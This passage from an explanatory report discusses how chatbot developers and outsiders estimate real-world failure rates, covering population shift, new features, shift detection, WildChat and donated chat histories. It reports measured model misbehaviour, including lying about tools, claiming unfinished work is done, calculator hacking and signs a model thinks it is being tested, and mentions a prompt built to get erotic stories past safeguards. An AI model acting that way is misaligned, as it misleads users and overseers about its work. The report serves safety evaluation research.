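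OpenAI also updated system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model, and made other adjustments during these deployments. Some of the weekly variation may therefore reflect new instructions rather than new conversations, and fresher prefixes would not correct for that. The weekly samples were also small. About 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over seven weeks is fewer than 30,000 a week, so a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and a count that low would vary widely by chance alone. The pattern also reversed above the 75th percentile, where changes between models were larger, and the comparison did not include GPT-5.4.

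The evidence weakly favours recent data. A reasonable compromise is to draw most prefixes from the latest few weeks and a smaller set from the same season a year earlier. For a September release, last September's conversations may be the best available evidence about students returning to school.

### How new features change users' histories

Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover sudden changes in what a model can do. All the releases they studied were Thinking models used in much the same product, so the old conversations still resembled the new ones. Several features introduced since 2024 have changed what a conversation contains.

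In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a user's past chats as well as saved notes. This changed the history that came with existing users' messages, even if those users did nothing differently. Something a person had written about a divorce in 2024 could now affect a reply about holiday plans. A developer who replays a conversation from March 2025 is therefore testing the same words without the history that could come with them today. Accounts also accumulate history as they age, so if sign-ups slow down, the typical message will come with more of it.

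OpenAI made its Advanced Voice mode broadly available to paying users in September 2024. Spoken conversations create a different problem because their transcripts lose tone and hesitation and may contain errors. If a person says "I'm fine" while crying, a model tested on the text gets less information than one that hears the audio, and so does a grader who reads the text.

Coding agents provide the clearest data on change after a launch. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users now run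 three or more agents at once at some point each week.

A Codex sample from January 2026 would therefore have been badly outdated by July, even though the product had the same name. Reweighting it towards long tasks would have relied on a few early users, most of them probably developers. Agents also make a single message a less useful unit of analysis. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so most of the model's input may be files and search results rather than the user's messages, and a failure may come hours after the user's last message.

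A before-and-after comparison needs a figure from just before the change. For example, OpenAI reports that images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, but it doesn't give the share just before the release. It also says that this kind of use had been growing all year. The feature may have accelerated that growth, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

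OpenAI divided the population when it introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The adult version's failure rate may have fallen even if its replies stayed the same, because fewer of its users were minors. The version for teenagers started with users who had histories from the adult version. A conversation prefix from July could contain a romantic roleplay that the new version should never begin, and a developer would want to know whether the new version stops it.

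A company can gather some of the missing data by giving a feature to a random 1% of users first. It can then compare their conversations with everyone else's in the same weeks to separate the feature's effect from seasonal change. Volunteers are a poorer sample because they tend to be enthusiasts. Even a random trial will miss effects that take months to develop, such as those of a memory feature that fills up over time.

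### When a model changes its own population

A new model can also change the population through its ordinary replies. Suppose that lonely people send 10% of a chatbot's messages, and that the chatbot encourages unhealthy reliance in 100 of every 100,000 replies to them and 10 of every 100,000 to others. The overall rate is 19 per 100,000. The company then releases a warmer model with the same failure rate in each group. Lonely people like it and send twice as many messages, which raises their share to 18% and the overall rate to 26 per 100,000.

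A forecast from old conversations would have missed this, because it combines the new model's failure rates with the old model's users:

Forecast = Σ p_old(s) · r_new(s)

Actual rate = Σ p_new(s) · r_new(s).

A chatbot can also look safer than it is if people stop using it after a harmful reply. The remaining users are those it serves well, so its failure rate falls even though the chatbot has not improved.

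In 2020, the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this general problem "performative prediction", in which people act on a model's predictions and thereby change the data on which the model will next be judged. They proved that a developer who repeatedly refits a model to its latest population will reach a stable point if the population reacts weakly enough to each change. The proof requires mathematical conditions that large neural networks don't meet, so it doesn't guarantee that chatbot developers will reach such a point. But it suggests checking whether the population changes less after each release.

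OpenAI's experiments provide limited evidence about such feedback. The 2.5× error includes any effect that GPT-5.4 had already had on its users' conversations, but Williams and colleagues measured real traffic only 7 to 21 days after the release. People can notice a new tone in that time, but they may need longer to form a habit or give up on the product. Repeating the measurement after three and six months would show whether slower effects exist.

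### How to detect a shift

The simplest method is to compare each group's share in an old sample and a new one. With a million messages in each, a company could detect a change of about 0.13 percentage points in a group that makes up 30% of traffic. Statistical significance is therefore a poor reason to redo the estimate, since almost every comparison will be significant. It is more useful to calculate how far the change would move the failure rate,

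Σ [p_new(s) − p_old(s)] · r(s),

separately for each kind of failure.

This method detects changes only in groups that the company has defined. To look for other changes, the company can train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones and test it on conversations not used in training. If the two sets are equally large and indistinguishable, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. OpenAI used a similar test when it asked a model to tell real coding sessions from simulated ones.

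Suppose the classifier is right 53% of the time on 10,000 conversations. The standard error is 0.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. An accuracy of a also implies that at least a fraction 2a − 1 of the old conversations, here 6%, would have to change for the two populations to match. The company can then read the conversations that the classifier most confidently labels as new to find out what they have in common.

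The classifier may find only trivial differences. Dates, new product names and phrases the older model often used could all reveal a conversation's age without affecting safety. Removing dates and using only the users' messages helps, although users' wording also depends on the replies they get.

A classifier can also miss the changes that matter most. If messages with signs of psychosis doubled from 0.01% to 0.02% of traffic, and nothing else changed, even a perfect classifier would be right only 50.005% of the time. Counting those messages directly would reveal the change, since a million messages would contain about 200 of them instead of 100. A developer therefore needs to count the rare dangers it knows about, as well as use a classifier to look for changes it hasn't thought of.

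The classifier's output can also supply weights for the old data. If the old and new samples are the same size and the classifier gives an old conversation a 75% chance of being new, that conversation gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. Weighting works only where the old data contain conversations similar to the new ones. New conversations that the classifier identifies as new with near certainty probably have no old counterpart, and their share is a rough estimate of q.

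### When to make a new estimate

A company could decide in advance which events require a new population estimate, so that nobody has to argue for one just before a release. The following rules are a proposal, not an industry standard.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model is about to launch | Draw new prefixes from the latest weeks |
| A feature adds to what the model remembers, hears or can do | Test it separately, and treat its use as uncovered until real conversations exist |
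| The company changes its age rules, prices or default settings | Recalculate the shares of users and histories |
| The chatbot enters a new country or a widely used app | Sample the new users separately |
| The company changes its logging, classifiers or data permissions | Run the old and new methods side by side for at least a month |
| New weights move any forecast by more than a fifth | Replace the old estimate |
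| Three months pass without any of these | Make a new estimate anyway |

The limit of a fifth is well below the 1.5× median error of OpenAI's forecasts, so it should catch a shift before it becomes the main source of error. It would cause false alarms for very rare failures, so a company could require a minimum number of cases before applying it. Three months is also a judgement. At the average pace since July 2024, work's share of ChatGPT messages would fall by about 2 points in three months, too little to noticeably change most failure rates. But a product that changes as fast as Codex did in early 2026 would need a new estimate every few weeks.

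## How well do public or donated conversations stand in for real traffic?

A chatbot company can draw a fresh sample from its own logs, but academics, regulators and safety organisations usually can't. Even in Anthropic's research pilot, they received only descriptions and counts. To measure failure rates, they therefore need a substitute population. The main candidates are WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and chat histories that people export from their own accounts and donate.

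### Who used WildChat

From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) offered free use of two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Visitors had to accept a consent form and confirm their choice in a pop-up window, but they didn't need an account. The researchers removed names and other identifying details and released 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

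The offer appealed most to people who couldn't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, accounted for 30% of the addresses. The chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared the link on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues expect developers and Reddit users to be overrepresented.

WildChat's creators suspect that anonymity attracted people with toxic requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, and about 89% of those flagged were for sexual content. The rate was 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes that collection as coming from a demonstration chatbot and a website where people compare models. A few people could have a large effect on such figures. One prompt designed to get erotic stories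 past the safeguards appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users.

The topics are unusual too. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% began with a request for writing help and only 6.7% with one about coding. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct cluster of people asking for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator.

A later version of WildChat has 4.7 million conversations and runs into 2025, but the extra data are less reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily activity, dropped 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses, and used no data from after August 2024. Other researchers change the population by filtering it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only English conversations, removed those labelled adversarial or explicit, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These filters are reasonable for studying everyday misunderstandings, but they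 remove many of the conversations in which a chatbot is most likely to break safety rules.

### OpenAI's test of WildChat

OpenAI could check WildChat against the real failure rates in ChatGPT, which outsiders don't have. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They graded the replies and compared the failure rates with those they later measured in ChatGPT.

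The mean multiplicative error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.0001).

These averages appear to be geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large errors. The rates Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4 give a geometric mean error of 1.75× for recent traffic. The arithmetic mean is higher, at 2.6×, because the forecast for calculator hacking was so far off.

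An outsider who knew GPT-5.2's real failure rates could have estimated GPT-5.4's without testing anything, by assuming they would be the same. The geometric mean error would have been about 1.8×, well below WildChat's average for the three models. Developers could therefore help outsiders a great deal by publishing the rates they measure. But outsiders would have to trust those rates, and assuming no change can't show whether a new model is better or worse than the old one.

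Evaluators using WildChat would have picked the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, which is significantly better than chance (p = 0.0025). Forecasts from recent traffic got the direction right 74% of the time, though for only nine kinds of failure.

Some of the extra error in the WildChat forecasts may be due to chance, because they used about half as many conversations as the forecasts from recent traffic. An evaluator could reduce this noise by using all one million WildChat conversations, if they could pay for the replies and grading.

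Real outsiders would probably do worse than OpenAI did in other respects. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that OpenAI ran the models with the safety systems it uses in ChatGPT. Someone using the API may get different instructions, tools and filters. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge whether the model had been dishonest.

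### Why the paper and the companion post give different figures

The two accounts cover different sets of models, and Sheahan and Carroll say this is why some of their figures differ from the paper's.

| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Kinds of failure | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error for dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour | 2.5× | 3.6× |
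| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1× | 4.0× |

The lists of failures also differ slightly. The post adds biological risk but leaves out sexual content involving minors and signs that a model thinks it is being tested. If these differences had little effect, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged between 5× and 6× to raise the mean from 2.5× to 3.6×. WildChat's accuracy may therefore vary a lot between models, so the 2.44× figure does not reliably predict the error for the next one.

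In the post, about 95% of WildChat's estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the overall correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65. More usefully, for a given kind of failure, the estimates tended to put the five models in the right order (mean rank correlation 0.57).

Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work is done. They put the raw errors at about 37 times those in the other categories. This can't be the typical ratio, because the six categories are among the eight whose mean error was 3.6×.

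A likely explanation is that the 37 comes from arithmetic means. If nine errors are 2× and a tenth is 500×, their arithmetic mean is 52× but their geometric mean is 3.5×. So WildChat may have given usable estimates for most tool-related failures and missed a few almost completely. It revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though that failure involves a search tool and did not exist when people wrote its conversations.

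WildChat could be especially useful for comparing companies, which don't share their logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a test developed at Anthropic that uses invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). But two tests can agree without either matching real use, and OpenAI had no production rates for its competitors' models to check against. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat might predict OpenAI's models unusually well, because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models.

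### How a skewed sample can come close

WildChat's users were self-selected, and their conversations were two to three years old when OpenAI tested them, so it is surprising that the estimates were usually of the right order of magnitude. A comparison of topics helps explain why.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted WildChat conversations and the chat histories of their paid donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into the same categories. They could compare the two sets only for India and Brazil.

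| Share of conversations | WildChat | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| India: programming | 34.4% | 7.6% |
| India: requests for specific information | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Brazil: programming | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Brazil: requests for specific information | 18.0% | 19.1% |

WildChat overrepresented programming by a factor of 4.5 in India and 7 in Brazil. Suppose a failure never happens in conversations about programming and is equally common in all others. Those other conversations make up 65.6% of the Indian part of WildChat instead of 92.4%, so it would understate the failure rate by a factor of only 1.4. If the failure happened only when people asked for specific information, the factor would be 2.8. Even a badly distorted mix of topics can produce errors no larger than those OpenAI found. The error has no such limit when a failure depends on something that WildChat hardly contains, such as a long task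 with tools.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four- to sevenfold figure covers only WildChat users with at least ten conversations, who are a small minority. Among such users in Britain, 66% of conversations were about writing, including the 40% that were about fiction. An evaluator who cut the weight of programming everywhere would therefore make the British sample less representative. The donors are also an imperfect standard, since 8.5% of their conversations were requests for technical help, compared with 14% in OpenAI's global figures.

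OpenAI's test provides almost no evidence about personal histories. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. WildChat's users had no accounts, so there were no saved memories to restore.

### What donated histories add

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that WildChat contains few long user histories. Nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users in the expanded version had only one conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Some of those 837 may be several people sharing a connection, because researchers identify users by internet address.

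Karnam and colleagues therefore asked people for their records. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT lets users export their conversations. Other researchers have collected histories in similar ways.

| Study | Donors | Conversations | Male | How the researchers found donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 | 202,590 | 66% | Paid, through the crowdwork site Clickworker |
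| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 138,231 | 61% | Paid, through the research site Prolific |
| Fang and colleagues | 82 | 48,495 | 61% | Social media, with a personal report in return |

(The last row refers to Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, whose donors were adults in the United States.)

Whole histories let researchers separate changes in how many people do something from changes in how much they do it. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the role that ChatGPT played in each exchange. The share of donors who treated it as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Over the same period, companionship grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's exchanges. A random sample of messages would have shown this modest growth but not that most donors were now using ChatGPT as a companion occasionally. The exact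 figures are uncertain because only 72% of GPT-4o's role labels were correct in a manual check.

Donors also wrote their messages before anyone asked to study them, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that researchers might publish theirs. Donors can report their own age and gender, so researchers don't have to guess them from names. Using self-reported gender, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that coursework accounted for 33% of women's ChatGPT conversations in Pakistan and 20% of men's, although only 50 of their Pakistani donors were women.

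Their study also shows how much a description of users depends on the categories used. An algorithm sorted each country's conversations into several dozen groups, and health was the largest in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%). When the researchers merged the groups into ten broad themes, health fell to fourth in India, behind programming, finance and education, and to a close second in Brazil. Health's share of conversations is less sensitive to such choices than its rank, so it is a better guide for a developer deciding how many health tests to write.

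### Who donates, and what they leave out

Researchers can partly correct for the differences between the donors and ChatGPT's users. In all three studies, more than 60% of donors were men, whereas slightly over half of ChatGPT users whose names suggest a gender have feminine names. Weighting can correct this imbalance, but it can do little for groups that are almost absent. Only four of Karnam and colleagues' donors were 65 or older, and none of the three studies reports donors under 18.

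Recruitment also affects what people talk about. Advice on earning money online was a prominent topic in India and Pakistan, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suspect that recruiting gig workers inflated its share. Entry requirements can have a larger effect. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, while the median donor in the four-country study had 60. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) draws on chat histories from 52 people, all of whom regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal or subjective matters. Such samples are useful for studying how heavy or personal use develops, but they would greatly overstate how common it is.

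Large numbers of conversations can also hide how few people supplied them. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information than a conversation with somebody new. If n is the number of conversations, m the average number per person and ρ the correlation between two conversations from the same person, the effective sample size is roughly

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

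Suppose the correlation between failures in the same person's conversations is 0.05, an invented figure. Karnam and colleagues' 138,000 conversations from 300 people would then be about as informative as 5,800 conversations, each from a different person. Collecting more conversations from the same 300 people could never raise that figure above 300/0.05, or 6,000. The 202,590 conversations from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's larger group would be equivalent to about 22,000 from different people. The correlation will differ between kinds of failure, and it is probably high for failures that depend on a user's saved memories.

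The most serious problem for safety testing is that donors can withhold conversations. Fang and colleagues let people delete anything from their histories before submitting them, and found that many common privacy protections did not remove the fear of being judged. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) suggests that people hide some uses more than others. In an experiment with 300 users, the type of task affected their intention to conceal AI use, mainly by changing how harshly they expected others to judge them. The study examined secrecy in general rather than data donation, but donors seem likely to delete embarrassing or distressing conversations first.

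A deletion can also remove the context that makes a later request dangerous, such as a mention of anorexia. Researchers could ask donors to mark the general topic of anything they remove, so graders at least know context is missing.

The way researchers analyse donated histories can create other errors. Fang and colleagues had a language model write a humorous report on each donor that always included three "red flags", so every donor was criticised for something. They report that 73.2% of donors showed signs of relying too much on AI, but this is the share whose red flags included that criticism, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate of how many users are over-reliant. They also analysed only users' messages, so they couldn't measure how often the chatbot replied badly.

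Privacy limits how far others can reuse donated histories. Fang and colleagues kept only the resulting analysis, and Karnam and colleagues promised not to share their data and to delete them within three years of finishing the project. A new evaluator would usually have to recruit new donors. WildChat is open to everyone, so results are easy to check, but developers can also train on it. A model trained on those conversations might behave better in them than in new ones.

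The donation studies include long histories, which are rare in WildChat, but nobody has checked them against real failure rates as OpenAI has done for WildChat. A developer could do so by replaying donated conversations with its model and comparing the results with production. The exports that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected record when ChatGPT updated its memory, which might let testers reconstruct part of what it had stored about a person at the time. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to validate public datasets that include long conversations, tools and several sessions with the same user. If a developer published the errors separately for people with short and long histories, outsiders could see whether a substitute population works for the users whose histories matter most.
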